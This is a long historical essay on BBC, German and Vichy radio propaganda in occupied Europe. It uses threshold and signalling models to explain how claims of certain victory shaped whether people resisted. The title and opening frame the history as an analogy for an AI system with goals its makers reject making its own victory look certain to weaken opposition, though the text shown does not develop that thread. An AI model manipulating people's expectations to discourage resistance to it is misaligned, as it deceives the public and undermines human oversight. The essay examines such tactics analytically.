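# Radio propaganda and expectations of victory in occupied Europe, with the question of how an AI might make its own victory look certain

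## Occupied Europe, its radios and the threshold for taking sides

Between 1940 and 1944 the British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC) and German-controlled radio stations competed for listeners in the countries Germany had occupied. Much of what they broadcast concerned who was going to win the war. Propagandists on both sides tried to influence people's expectation of victory, meaning which side they thought would win, which can differ a good deal from which side they wanted to win. The propagandists assumed that this expectation would affect what people did, such as whether a mayor handed over a list of names or a railwayman sent a wagon to the wrong town. The episode also offers a comparison for a newer worry, that an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursuing goals its makers would reject could weaken opposition by making its own victory look certain.

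By mid-1941 Germany and its allies held most of the continent west of the Soviet Union. German troops had entered the Czech lands in March 1939, Poland that September, Denmark and Norway in April 1940, the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg and France in May 1940, and Yugoslavia and Greece in April 1941. The form of rule varied. Civilian commissioners who answered to Hitler ran Norway and the Netherlands, and a general ran Belgium. Denmark kept its king and its elected government under German supervision. Germany annexed western Poland and governed the centre of the country, with great brutality, from Kraków. In France the German army held Paris, the north and the Atlantic coast, while Marshal Philippe Pétain's government ruled the south from Vichy until German troops occupied that area too in November 1942. Germany and its allies divided Yugoslavia and Greece among themselves.

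Collaboration could mean keeping a ration office open under German orders, taking German contracts, or putting on a German uniform. Resistance ranged as widely, from copying out a news bulletin or hiding a fugitive to blowing up a railway line. Most people, for most of the war, did neither. They went to work, queued for food and watched how the war was going, and they were the most important audience for anyone trying to persuade the public which side would win. *The War of Words* (Briggs, 1970), a history of British wartime broadcasting, quotes BBC analysts who complained in the autumn of 1940 of "a paralysing attitude of wait and see" in the French colonies. The analysts attributed it to officials who wanted to keep their posts and colonists who could not tell what was coming.

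### How a voice from England reached the continent

An ordinary household radio in 1940 received medium wave, on wavelengths of roughly 200 to 600 metres. More expensive sets also received short wave, from about 10 to 100 metres. By day, a medium-wave signal travels mainly along the ground and fades out after a few hundred kilometres. The part that travels upward enters the D layer, a band of electrically charged air that exists only in sunlight. This layer absorbs more radio energy at lower frequencies, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *The Ionosphere and the Sun*.

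At night the D layer disappears. The signal then carries on to higher layers, somewhere between 100 and 300 kilometres up, which bend it back to earth a long way from where it started. Listeners more than 300 kilometres from a transmitter then get strong signals from stations they would not hear by day, as the Medium Wave Circle's *MW Propagation* describes. Paris is about 340 kilometres from London, and Oslo well over 1,000. The effect is large enough that the American regulator, the FCC, still requires most medium-wave stations in the United States to cut their power or close down at night, so that they do not drown one another out. (Sunspots also changed how well the BBC came through in Italy, an accident that Gagliarducci, Onorato and colleagues (2020), in *War of the Waves*, used to measure what the broadcasts did.)

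So the evening was the time to listen, and it also suited working people. The BBC's first Dutch bulletin, in April 1940, went out at five in the afternoon. Its European news editor, Noel Newsome, complained that at that hour "the average Dutchman is not at home". After the invasion, the BBC added a late-evening bulletin.

Short wave gets past the D layer more easily because its frequencies are higher, and it can cross oceans by bouncing between the upper layers and the ground. Reception was unreliable, though. According to Mansell's *Let Truth Be Told*, the BBC's chief engineer held back a short-wave service in 1927 because of fading, distortion and interference. Short wave also had fewer listeners, but it became more attractive where the Germans jammed the medium-wave broadcasts. Briggs mentions a boom in short-wave sets at Clermont-Ferrand in late 1940.

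Ownership of sets was very uneven. Briggs gives figures for 1938:

| Country | Radio sets, 1938 |
| --- | --- |
| France | 4,164,000 |
| Netherlands | 1,072,000 |
| Czechoslovakia | 1,000,000 |
| Poland | 869,000 |
| Belgium | 857,000 |
| Denmark | 704,000 |
| Norway | 305,000 |
| Yugoslavia | 113,000 |
| Greece | 23,000 |

That comes to about one set for every five Danes, one for every ten French people, one for every forty Poles and one for every three hundred Greeks. Albania had about three thousand sets when the BBC began its Albanian service in November 1940.

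These figures understate the audience, because people shared radios and the news they heard. In October 1940 the Paris correspondent of the Spanish newspaper *Ya* described "a veritable pandemonium of British radios" coming from windows and balconies, and the royalist paper *L'Action Française* complained that whole streets could hear London at 8:15 p.m. Radios were scarce in Poland and people could be killed for listening, but a minister told the House of Commons that more than twenty underground newspapers there drew their material from the BBC. One hidden radio could therefore supply news to thousands of readers. The minister was asking for money at the time, so he chose his strongest examples.

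Anyone who heard the London news through a neighbour's open window also learned that the neighbour listened to it, which they could not have got from a printed sheet.

### The broadcasters

Listeners in France could choose between the German-controlled French-language station Radio Paris, the Pétain government's national station Radio Vichy, and the BBC's French broadcasts, known as Radio Londres. Elsewhere the occupiers took over the national stations, such as Hilversum in the Netherlands, and broadcasts from London were their main rival.

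The BBC started broadcasting in foreign languages late and then expanded fast. Hansard (1942), the official record of Parliament, has the figures Ernest Thurtle of the Ministry of Information gave the Commons on 17 February 1942. In September 1939 the BBC broadcast in nine foreign languages for 44 hours a week. It had reached 16 languages by that December, 32 a year later, and 40 by December 1941, when it broadcast for 231 hours a week. The European Service, which broadcast to the continent, used 22 languages on two parallel networks.

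Kenneth Pickthorn, a Conservative MP who had advised the War Office on conditions inside Germany in 1918, said in the same debate that it was a great mistake to judge the usefulness of propaganda by hours on the air. He thought British propaganda in the First World War had achieved nothing except when it came straight after a victory, and that until the next victories arrived the BBC could do little more than build a reputation for truth.

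However, listeners could infer how the war was going from the amount of broadcasting. In September 1940, with bombs falling around its headquarters, the BBC merged its two European networks into one. A prominent Czech warned that many people would conclude that London was "going the way of Paris", though nothing in the bulletins had suggested it. Shorter programmes were enough to create perceived momentum, the belief that one side is gaining, whether or not it is.

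Several of the defeated governments had moved to London and wanted the microphone for themselves. How much of it they got depended on their politics and on British departments that disagreed with one another. The Dutch did best. The Ministry of Information reasoned that a broadcast would carry more weight if it seemed to come from the Dutch government and not the British one, so it conceded a daily quarter of an hour of "free time", subject to a check of the scripts. Radio Oranje opened on 28 July 1940 with a speech by Queen Wilhelmina. (The BBC's own Dutch editor thought the early programmes sounded like the musings of "a few tired old men".)

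The Norwegians complained so bitterly about the BBC's "disheartening" programmes that the matter reached Churchill. They settled for lending the BBC two broadcasters. The Norwegian government paid their salaries, but the BBC kept the final say. Belgium's position was awkward because its king had stayed in the occupied country, and the BBC started its own Belgian service on 28 September 1940, broadcasting for ten minutes a day, alternately in French and Flemish. Victor de Laveleye, who ran the French side, soon proposed the letter V as a sign of resistance. The Polish government sponsored part of two programmes a week and pressed unsuccessfully during 1940 for terms like those of the Dutch. The Czechs did not officially ask for free time at that stage, though their leader Edvard Beneš spoke on the air in September.

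From 1941 the Political Warfare Executive (PWE) decided what the BBC told occupied Europe. Streatfield (1949) dates the PWE to September of that year in *The Major Developments in Political Warfare Throughout the War, 1938–1945*, an official history that the government classed as top secret. Before then several departments had been doing the same job and getting in each other's way. After the fall of France the government had given sabotage and propaganda to the new Special Operations Executive, and the PWE took over the propaganda. The PWE answered at first to three ministers and soon to two, the Foreign Secretary and the Minister of Information. Streatfield regarded this arrangement as a problem for as long as the PWE existed.

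Streatfield defined political warfare as "the systematic process of influencing the will and so directing the actions" of people in enemy and occupied territory. The PWE directed both white propaganda, which names its true source, and black propaganda, which pretends to come from someone else. The BBC's broadcasts were white, and secret black stations had been on the air since the summer of 1940. Sir Ian Fraser, a BBC governor and member of Parliament, told the Commons in the 1942 debate that the governors no longer controlled what the BBC said to occupied countries, but still felt bound to raise the alarm if it broadcast untruths.

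Streatfield acknowledged that the evidence of results was mostly about how many people had heard the broadcasts or read the leaflets, with much less on what those people then did.

### Why the expected winner matters

A forecast of victory could change people's conduct by raising their estimate of the chance of winning. Suppose a person joins the resistance only if that chance, multiplied by the gain from having joined, exceeds the harm they expect from joining. If the gain is 10 and the harm is 3, they join when they put the chance above 3 divided by 10, or 0.3. A broadcaster who raises their estimate from 0.25 to 0.35 therefore changes what they do without changing what they want. The occupier can also deter them without changing their estimate, by punishing resistance more harshly. If that raises the harm to 6, the threshold rises to 0.6.

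The problem with this rule is that one railwayman's choice does not decide whether Belgium is liberated. If the Allies win, he is free whether or not he helped them, so his freedom cannot be part of the 10. The economist Timur Kuran built this point into a model of revolution in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989). In the model, people treat the political outcome as given, because their own influence on it is negligible. They weigh only the personal rewards and punishments for taking a side in public and the discomfort of pretending to hold views they don't. The expected winner still matters, because the winner will hand out jobs and prison sentences afterwards, but the number of other people on each side now matters as well.

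A Belgian clerk in 1941 might want Britain to win, expect Germany to win, and believe that the neighbours have accepted the occupation. The last of these is a second-order belief, meaning a belief about what other people believe or are willing to do. The three are separate, and radio could influence any of them. It could persuade people, changing what they think or want, or help those who already agree to coordinate, which may require no change of opinion.

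The sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) is the standard account of how a person's decision to act depends on how many others are acting. He defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does, which is the point at which the benefits of acting begin to exceed the drawbacks. He imagined a hundred people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person at 0 breaks a window, the person at 1 joins in, then the person at 2, until all hundred are rioting. If the person at 1 is replaced by another at 2, the average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, but nobody joins the person who breaks the window. Macy and Evtushenko, in *Threshold Models Revised*, credit Granovetter with shifting attention from how strongly a group feels on average to how the feeling is distributed.

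In general, if *r*(*t*) is the share of people acting at one moment, the share acting at the next is

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)],

where *F* gives the proportion of people whose thresholds are at or below that level. The process stops when the two sides are equal.

In Granovetter's model, people join a riot once the number of rioters they can see reaches their threshold. People in an occupied town could seldom see much of what others were doing, so they had to go by what they heard. Suppose ten of them have thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. At first, only the person with a threshold of 0 acts, because nobody has a threshold of 1. If all ten then come to believe that three people have acted, the four with thresholds of 3 or less will act. That is enough for the person at 4 to join, which is enough for the person at 5, and so on until all ten have acted.

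The report has the same effect whether or not it was true. By the time anyone could check, each of the first four has three companions, as many as any of them required, so nobody would stop if the lie were exposed. Concealment has the opposite effect. Ten people with thresholds from 0 to 9 would all act if they could see one another, but if an occupier hides the first act, only one person acts.

Kuran's model helps explain where the thresholds come from and why people guess them so badly. Each person has a private preference *x*, running from 0 (for the government) to 1 (for the opposition), and must back one side in public. Write *S* for the share of people whom this person expects to back the opposition. The person sides with the opposition when

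*F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*) > *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*).

Here *F* is the personal reward of belonging to the opposition (unrelated to Granovetter's *F*), and *f* is the personal reward of belonging to the government. Each reward grows as its side gains followers. *N* is the satisfaction of being honest.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the reward for declaring support for either side is 1 plus 6 times that side's share of supporters, and honesty is worth 4 times the match between what a person thinks and what that person declares. Someone who detests the government completely (*x* = 1) comes out against it once *S* passes one sixth, and someone at 0.75 does so once *S* passes one third. Now suppose everyone in a country is at 0.75. They all prefer the opposition, but as long as each expects fewer than a third of the others to say so, nobody does, and the government appears to have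 everyone's support. If they all came to expect that 40 per cent would speak out, they would all speak out.

Kuran calls this concealment preference falsification. It also misleads the people who do it, because each takes the others' silence for consent. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) applied the idea to the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments. He argued that people had given governments they privately despised an "aura of invincibility" by hiding their dislike.

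Kuran's threshold argument fits occupied Europe only in part. He was writing about governments that fall when their subjects desert them, but the German army would not leave Norway just because Norwegians learned that they shared a dislike of the occupation. The outcome of the war depended mainly on armies, and listeners had to judge it separately from what their neighbours thought. The argument applies better to what people could do among themselves during the occupation, such as striking, passing on a newspaper or refusing to serve on a German-sponsored council.

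It also gives small acts a value beyond the damage they do. *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) models a revolutionary vanguard that uses violence to change how widespread the public believes hostility to the government is. In the model, the same starting conditions can lead to a situation in which revolution may happen or to one in which it certainly will not. On this view, derailing a train is partly a way to show the public that others oppose the occupier, and chalking a V on a wall does the same with much less effort.

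An announcement can also bring people out too soon. If the ten townspeople have thresholds of 0, 3, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9, and a broadcast again tells them that three have acted, only two come out. The second finds one other person there instead of three. That mistake could be embarrassing in peacetime, but under occupation it could be fatal. In June 1940 the BBC's director-general, Frederick Ogilvie, wanted the BBC to adopt the motto "Every patriot a saboteur". Briggs reports that the officials who met to discuss the idea rejected it because premature efforts ended with the Germans executing "the best people before the time was ripe". One propaganda official told Ogilvie that the existing policy for Poland and Czechoslovakia was to advise people to bide their time.

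## German radio's claims that the war was already won

While officials in London advised people to bide their time, German broadcasters told them that waiting was pointless because Germany had already won. The broadcasters made some version of this claim from May 1940 until the summer of 1944, supporting it at first with Germany's very fast military advance and by the end with a promise about secret weapons.

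A claim that Germany has already won the war can work on listeners who believe it, because they then think a German victory is more likely and act accordingly. It might also work on listeners who think it is nonsense, if the way it reaches them shows how much Germany controls.

### The radio offensive against France

*Voices in the Darkness* (E. Tangye Lean, 1943) prints a day-by-day log of what German, French, Dutch and Belgian stations broadcast between 8 May and 17 June 1940. Lean worked for the BBC and admitted that he had listened to German radio "as a counsel for the prosecution". His log contains less than half of one per cent of what was broadcast in French, and he chose the extracts. It is good evidence of what an announcer said on a particular evening, but weaker evidence of how often German announcers lied.

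The Germans already had an audience when the invasion began. Radio Stuttgart started programmes in French in 1937 and had nine a day by 1939, according to *Hitler's Airwaves* (Bergmeier and Lotz, 1997). Its best-known speaker was Paul Ferdonnet, a right-wing French journalist, who repeatedly said that England meant to fight to the last Frenchman. He and his colleague André Obrecht also broadcast small, exact facts about the French army. In March 1940 they correctly told a division at Mourmelon that it would leave ten days later than planned. People soon credited them with scoops they had never had. Listeners are more likely to believe a speaker's claims about who will win if he seems to know when a division will move.

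Many French listeners had stopped trusting their own radio. Lean read a hundred letters praising the BBC and found almost as many denouncing the French stations, though people who write to the BBC are unlikely to be a fair sample of French listeners.

Germany also ran black stations that posed as French ones. Radio Humanité claimed to be the voice of the banned Communist Party, while La Voix de la Paix (the Voice of Peace) and Le Réveil de la France claimed to speak for patriots who wanted the war stopped. Büro Concordia, a secret office in Berlin, ran all of them. During the campaign La Voix de la Paix and Le Réveil spread from short wave to medium and long wave, where far more people could hear them.

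Lean thought the broadcasts and the advance helped each other. Announcers read out the name of each captured town, which made people in the next town more inclined to give up. The advance also gave the Germans more transmitters, and Hilversum, Brussels and Luxembourg were all carrying German programmes within two weeks of the invasion.

At 8:30 p.m. on 13 May, German announcers told the Dutch that their country had surrendered. It did not surrender until seven the following evening. On 7 June La Voix de la Paix told listeners that France had started with 97 divisions and lost 37, while Germany had 180, so the Germans outnumbered the French three to one. A few days later its announcers said that saboteurs had poisoned several reservoirs, that Paris was burning and that all was lost. On 12 June the official German service urged the French to go out into the streets and demand peace. Late the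 next afternoon the German High Command radioed the commander of Paris to demand the city, but somebody at a barricade fired on the German envoy. The Germans sent a second message at 11:30 that night and immediately received a reply that the French army was ready to hand Paris over.

At half past twelve on 17 June, Marshal Pétain told the French that the fighting must stop. German announcers kept demanding surrender until a quarter past ten that night. Lean thought this was because they had not expected France to give in so soon.

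Goebbels, the propaganda minister, told his staff on 18 June that the broadcasts had been a complete success and deserved much of the credit for France's collapse. Six days earlier, he had hoped that the people of Paris would rise against their government, but they had fled instead. Bergmeier and Lotz report that American analysts disagreed about the broadcasts' role. Charles Rolo and Edmond Taylor attributed the collapse largely to German propaganda, while a Dr Muehlen thought that the French far right had mattered more. Lean considered the question meaningless, because radio had been one part of a machine whose parts all worked together. The broadcasts were most intense in the weeks when the German army was winning, so nobody can now separate their effects from the army's.

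Much of what the Germans said about France was true. Brussels, Antwerp, Boulogne and Calais fell more or less when the announcers said they had, the government left Paris, and the French army had collapsed. French stations were much less accurate. On 18 May a French announcer told listeners in Austria that the Blitzkrieg had already failed. On 4 June Radio Paris, still in French hands, cited the sailing dates of an Italian liner as a hopeful sign that Italy would stay out of the war, but Italy declared war six days later. On 16 June French radio passed on a rumour that Soviet troops were marching towards the German frontier, and a French captain wrote in his diary that this slender hope had restored some of his confidence. Anyone who compared the two sides' broadcasts that month had good reason to think the Germans knew more about who was winning.

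German radio was wrong when it extended its claim of victory from France to the whole war. On 27 May announcers told Flemish soldiers that the capture of the Channel ports meant the defeat of England and the end of the war. On 4 June they called the fighting in Flanders the greatest battle of annihilation of all time, although about 338,000 Allied soldiers had just escaped from Dunkirk. In the summer of 1940 the overwhelming majority of Germans thought victory and peace were a few days away, according to Kirwin's thesis *Nazi Domestic Propaganda and Popular Response, 1943-45* (1979), which relies heavily on the regime's secret reports on public mood.

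A person in Lille or Utrecht in July 1940 could have concluded from the occupation they saw around them that Germany would win, without being deceived by anyone.

### Fanfares and the New Order

The bulletin of 4 June was a *Sondermeldung*, a special announcement. German radio followed it with a Dutch hymn of thanksgiving, the national anthem, three minutes' silence, Beethoven, "The Watch on the Rhine" and a song about parachutists, and then the announcer read the bulletin again. A year later, a week after the invasion of the Soviet Union, there was also a countdown. On 29 June 1941, announcers interrupted programmes to say that a communiqué would follow in ten minutes, and then in five, with marches in between. Loudspeakers carried all this along the main streets of Berlin. Trumpets and a drum roll then introduced the news.

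German stations also broadcast the excitement in Germany to listeners abroad. On the evening France asked for terms, Dutch listeners heard about a fat little man on a Berlin bus who shouted to everybody to get off because there was a *Sondermeldung* (special announcement).

The broadcasters also told people under occupation that the future was already settled. Announcers treated the "New Order", the German name for a Europe reorganised under German leadership, as something that had already happened. The day after the Dutch surrender, Dutch radio told listeners to put their clocks forward by an hour and forty minutes, to German time. A day later, a German speaker said the Netherlands could soon double its output of ships, cattle, eggs and fruit. In July 1941 the Germans even took over the letter V as a sign of their own victory.

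When Vidkun Quisling, the Norwegian fascist leader, became prime minister in 1942, the Oslo station told the public to line the route of a parade in which only uniformed units would march. A broadcast in Afrikaans told listeners in South Africa that huge crowds had cheered him repeatedly. Lean pointed out that by telling different audiences different things, the Germans could, in theory, tell each occupied country that it was the only one foolish enough to reject the New Order. That would have been an attempt to change a second-order belief, meaning a belief about what other people believe. It depended on people not knowing what other countries were told, but many listened to broadcasts meant for those countries.

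### Claims as displays of power

On 30 January 1942, after a speech by Hitler, an announcer read out the stations that had relayed it, from Oslo and Paris to Athens, Riga, Minsk and Smolensk. The speech was in German, so many listeners outside Germany could not have followed it. Lean thought the Germans used the list to advertise how far Hitler's power extended.

The political scientist Haifeng Huang argued in *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015) that propaganda of this kind can work without persuading anybody. When a government can make people sit through messages that they all recognise as propaganda, they infer that it is well organised and well funded, and that opposing it would be dangerous. Huang tested the idea on Chinese students, who had to take political education courses that most of them disliked. Students more exposed to the material were no more satisfied with the system of government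 than the others, but they were more likely to think the regime strong and less willing to take part in dissent.

A review on the blog Abandoned Footnotes (2015), also called *Propaganda as Signaling*, welcomed the argument but questioned the mechanism. The students who remembered more may have been better at judging the government's strength, although Huang had allowed for their academic standing. The review also quotes the historian Paul Veyne, who thought that loudspeakers in the streets of an authoritarian country matter more because they are everywhere than because of what they broadcast.

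Huang's experiment in *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* gives the idea firmer support. Huang randomly assigned 598 Chinese internet users to read either nothing or one of three crude pieces of state propaganda, such as a gushing poem about Xi Jinping. Those who read the propaganda had a lower opinion of the country and its government than those who read nothing, and were less willing to protest, by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huang did not report how strong the readers thought the state was, so the explanation that propaganda deters protest by showing the state's power is inferred from those two results. In *How Soft Propaganda Persuades*, Mattingly and Yao (2022) put more weight on the emotional pull of subtler material, such as television dramas.

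A display only says something about strength if a weaker state would find it harder to put on. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that Germany is strong or weak. If a weak Germany would be just as ready to announce that it had won, the announcement should leave the listener's estimate at 50 per cent. Relaying a speech from Smolensk is harder. If a strong Germany would always manage it and a weak one only one time in ten, hearing the relay should raise the estimate to 1 divided by 1.1, or about 91 per cent. (The numbers are invented.)

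But the listener has mainly learned that Germany holds Smolensk. That is a good reason to fear the German police and to expect more harm from resisting. It is much weaker evidence about whether Germany can defeat the Soviet Union and the United States. No foreign army was advancing on the government that Huang's students and internet users lived under, so that government could expect to stay in power if it could control its own people. In occupied Europe, the Germans could completely control a town and still be losing the war.

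In 1940, Germany's visible control of European broadcasting supported its claim that the war was already won. A Dutch listener could dismiss everything the announcers said about English treachery and still notice that Hilversum was now a German station. By 1942 that control looked a little less secure. Lean reports that Finland, Italy, Denmark and Switzerland all avoided relaying Hitler's January speech, although the announcer listed them among the countries carrying it. In May, saboteurs blew up Radio Paris's long-wave transmitter. Lean doesn't say what listeners made of the announcer's list, so we can only guess how it affected them.

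### "The campaign in the East is decided"

On 3 October 1941 Hitler gave a speech that German radio carried to Germany and the occupied countries. The Press Association's *War Situation In Review* quoted him as saying that a gigantic operation had been in progress in the east for 48 hours and would help to defeat the enemy. Six days later his press chief, Otto Dietrich, announced in Berlin that the operation had succeeded.

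Time's *Moscow's Fate, Not Man's* described how Dietrich, who had just flown in from Hitler's headquarters, addressed the foreign press in the auditorium of the Propaganda Ministry, in front of a map of Russia three times his height. He told the correspondents that he had never misled them about the campaign in the west, and he pledged his good name that his news was true. He said that the last intact Soviet armies, under Marshal Timoshenko, were trapped in two pockets at Vyazma and Bryansk, that Marshal Budyonny's armies in the south had been routed, and that the best of Marshal Voroshilov's troops were trapped in Leningrad. He concluded that "for all military purposes Soviet Russia is done with".

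Dietrich was relying on the credibility the Germans had gained in 1940, when they were right about France and the French were wrong. He asked the correspondents to extend the same trust to a claim they couldn't check.

The Nazi Party newspaper went further the next morning. The Völkischer Beobachter's *The Campaign in the East is Finished!* (1941) told readers that seven days had been enough to deal the Soviet Union its death blow, and that Stalin had no prospect of rebuilding a significant army over the winter. The German headline used the word *entschieden*, "decided", which allows for more fighting, but the article suggested that little remained. A confidential instruction to magazine editors of the same date, in Zeitschriften-Dienst's *The Invasion of the Soviet Union* (1941), was more careful, saying that the situation had "in some sense" reached a decision.

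Goebbels did not control the newspapers, and the headlines alarmed him. He wrote in his diary that hard days doubtless lay ahead and that he hoped to God there would be no psychological backlash. Time magazine also raised doubts immediately, asking about Leningrad, Odessa and the armies that might be beyond the Urals.

The two encirclements were real and among the largest of the war. But the Soviet Union had other armies, and in early December, about eight weeks after Dietrich spoke, they attacked outside Moscow and drove the Germans back.

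It is hard to say how much this damaged the credibility of German propaganda. Kirwin found a marked fall in German morale during the winter retreat, and the advances of the following summer did not restore the confidence of 1940. But the retreat would have depressed people whatever Dietrich had said. The lowest point in morale before the autumn of 1942 followed a cut in food rations and had nothing to do with the front.

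Better evidence comes from January 1943, when Hermann Göring declared that the Soviets were making their last effort. The SD, the security service of the SS, which compiled many of the reports on public mood, recorded people replying that the Russians had surprised them too often for them to hope so. They had been told before that the enemy was finished, and their reply is probably the clearest trace that the claims of 1941 left, although the SD report doesn't mention Dietrich.

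The announcement did little to demonstrate German power, since any government can call a press conference and a large map doesn't show the enemy's reserves. Its effect depended on people believing the claim, which was specific enough for anyone to check by Christmas.

### From promised victory to promised retaliation

In November 1942 Soviet forces surrounded the German Sixth Army at Stalingrad. By Hitler's decision, German newspapers and radio said almost nothing about the city for nearly eight weeks. Listeners used to fanfares noticed the silence. One rumour put the number of men trapped there at 80,000 to 100,000, a figure that was, if anything, too low. Kirwin found that Germans relied on letters from the front and talk with soldiers on leave, and that more of them were listening to foreign stations. On 3 February 1943 the government announced the army's destruction in a *Sondermeldung*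 (special announcement), a format that until then had brought only good news.

Kirwin divides nearly all German propaganda after Stalingrad into fear and consolation. Propagandists told Germans that losing the war would mean their destruction, above all by the Bolsheviks, and then had to give them reason to think Germany could still avoid losing. The fear was not hard to arouse. In late January 1943 the SD found most people convinced that defeat would mean total ruin, though a few said it would be "only half so bad".

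The French had already heard this argument many times. Before the end of 1942 a speaker on Radio Paris warned that a British and Soviet victory would bring political commissars, deportations and the execution of priests, and Philippe Henriot took up the theme in his exchanges with London in 1944. A listener can accept this argument without expecting Germany to win, because it aims to change what the listener wants. The person in the earlier example, with a gain of 10 and a harm of 3, joins the resistance once they put the chance of an Allied victory above 30 per cent. If fear of what comes after liberation cuts the gain to 4, they join only when they put that chance above 75 per cent. A weakness of the argument is that a broadcaster who makes it admits that the Allies might win.

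The consolation was the promise of *Vergeltung*, or retaliation, in which new weapons would be used against Britain in return for the bombing of German cities. Kirwin used the SD's reports to trace how people responded to this promise. The reports covered Germans, many of them under bombardment, who badly wanted the weapons to exist. Most Belgians and Poles had no such reason to believe in them, so the reports do not show what people in occupied Europe thought.

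When Hitler promised retaliation in a speech in September 1943, people's doubts disappeared for a few days and then came back. The same thing happened after his speech in November. An SD report in October found that many people saw no way out except a miracle, and expected retaliation to be that miracle. They thought it would knock Britain out of the war within days or weeks. In December a newspaper article hinted that the date was near. A rumour then spread that people in western Germany had orders to stock their shelters for sixty hours, because the attack would last that long and the war would be over when they came out. Christmas passed without the promised retaliation. Kirwin compares the promise to a drug, because people complained bitterly about it but still searched every speech for more.

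To bridge the gap, the Luftwaffe resumed bombing London with ordinary aircraft from January to March 1944. The High Command claimed that 750 bombers had reached the city in two January raids. According to British accounts, 27 aircraft reached London in the first raid, and 15 dropped bombs inside its boundaries in the second. In March the *Völkischer Beobachter* reported that Hull harbour was burning after a raid in which no bombs fell on Hull. The authorities also forbade newspapers to print the British casualty figures for February, in case readers made comparisons.

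None of this helped for long, because the Allied bombers kept coming. In February the SD in Frankfurt reported that large parts of the population no longer believed in retaliation. On 6 June, the day the Allies landed in Normandy, the same office described a crisis of confidence.

A week later the first V1 flying bombs landed in the London area. The Germans launched about 8,000 of them over the next three months, and some 2,400 reached the city. The propagandists had told the truth about having new weapons but were wrong about what the weapons could do.

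When these promises worked, it was because people believed them. Their spirits rose until they noticed that nothing had followed, and Hitler's word persuaded them more than anything in the press. By then it was mostly the Allies who were displaying power, as people in Cologne and Frankfurt could tell from the bombers overhead. Huang warned that crude propaganda can damage a government's long-term prospects, especially when its power does not keep up with its claims, and Germany in 1944 fits that description well. In the countries it still occupied, however, its police and firing squads could go on deterring people who no longer expected it to win.

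## The BBC French Service against Radio Paris and Radio Vichy

The BBC could not use force in France, and in June 1940 it had no victories to report. British officials later said their first tasks that year were to counter French dislike of Britain and to rebuild confidence in Britain's power to continue the war. The first task concerned which side people wanted to win, and the second concerned which side they expected to win.

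The BBC began broadcasting in French on 27 September 1938, during the Munich crisis, with a translation of a speech by the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain. Until the war it had only three French announcers. By 19 June 1940 it was broadcasting six quarter-hour bulletins a day, and on 14 July a new French team took over the half-hour programme that followed the main evening news.

### An evening with Radio Londres

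The historian Aurélie Luneau gives the timetable in Chemins de mémoire's *Radio Londres, a weapon of war*. The programme opened at 8:15 p.m., or an hour later in winter, with ten minutes of news written in English and translated into French. At 8:25 the Free French, the followers of General Charles de Gaulle, had their own five-minute programme, *Honneur et Patrie* (Honour and Homeland). De Gaulle had rejected the armistice and was carrying on the war from London. His spokesman, the journalist Maurice Schumann, gave more than a thousand of these talks. De Gaulle spoke only 67 times in five years, though many listeners believed he and the BBC were the same thing.

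*Les Français parlent aux Français* (The French Speak to the French) aired from 8:30 until 9. Michel Saint-Denis, a theatre director who used the name Jacques Duchesne, ran it. Pierre Bourdan, who had worked for the Havas news agency, commented on the news, and Jean Oberlé, a former newspaper correspondent, wrote slogans. Pierre Dac, a comedian who had been very popular before the war, joined in late 1943 after being jailed in France and Spain on his way to London.

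The team mixed commentary with songs and sketches. In one series three friends with different opinions argued about the day's events. In another, a mock French Academy revised the dictionary to suit the occupation and marked "freedom" as a word temporarily removed. On Thursdays there was a children's programme in which Babar the elephant supported the Allies. (The evening's personal messages, some of them coded instructions to resisters, had a different purpose.)

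Oberlé's best-known contribution was a jingle, set to the tune of "La Cucaracha", with the message that Radio Paris lied and was German. This was a sensible line of attack because Radio Paris had French presenters and good entertainment. Courtois (2023), in *People's war*, describes it as a German-managed station disguised as a French voice. Anyone who hummed the tune could remind people nearby that Germans ran the station.

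German and Vichy speakers likewise called the French in London puppets of the British. A conscience clause in the staff's BBC contracts let them refuse any task they judged contrary to French interests. At a meeting on 3 October 1940, Duchesne, Bourdan and two British colleagues agreed that propaganda to France must reflect a French attitude. British censors still checked every programme, including de Gaulle's speeches.

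The French staff showed in the winter of 1942 that they were prepared to refuse. After landing in French North Africa in November, the Allies recognised Admiral François Darlan, until then one of the leading men in Pétain's government, as head of the territory. De Gaulle's speakers left the microphone on 21 November and Duchesne's team followed on 3 December. They returned only after Darlan's assassination on Christmas Eve. (Luneau describes the Free French as banned from the BBC at the time of the landings, so their absence may not have been entirely their own choice.)

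### Why the BBC reported defeats

In May 1941 a speaker on the French Service said its job was to report both good and bad news. French listeners had recently learned to distrust cheerful news, because their own state radio had kept promising them better things until the army collapsed.

The main reason for admitting defeats was to be believed about victories. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener thinks a battle is as likely to have been won as lost. One station announces a victory after every battle its side wins and after four out of five that its side loses. Its announcement should raise the listener's estimate only from 50 per cent to about 56. A second station also announces every victory, but falsely claims one after only one lost battle in twenty. Its announcement should raise the estimate to about 95 per cent. The drawback of admitting a defeat is that it makes winning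 the war look less likely at the time. This hurt the BBC mostly between 1940 and 1942, and the BBC could expect to benefit once the Allies started winning.

The University of Exeter's *BBC broadcast information about Britain’s military setbacks to win hearts and minds* reports Vike Plock's finding, from the archives of the BBC German Service, that the service followed the same policy of admitting defeats. Its staff wanted Germans to trust them before they tried to expose Nazi propaganda as lies. They also believed that listeners would take open admissions of defeat as a sign of confidence, because only a side sure of winning in the end could risk making them.

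This second reason is less convincing. The BBC was broadcasting disheartening news in 1940, when Britain was in real danger of losing, so its admissions were poor evidence of strength. Plock's evidence also comes from the BBC's files, which are a better guide to what the staff intended than to what Germans concluded.

The university's examples are not very good ones either. On 6 April 1940 the German Service reported that the German navy had sunk 52 Norwegian ships, with the loss of 392 lives, and in November 1942 it reported the scuttling of the French fleet at Toulon. Both were bad news for Germany's enemies, but neither was a British defeat. (The university attributes the scuttling to Allied forces. In fact the French navy sank its own ships to keep them out of German hands.)

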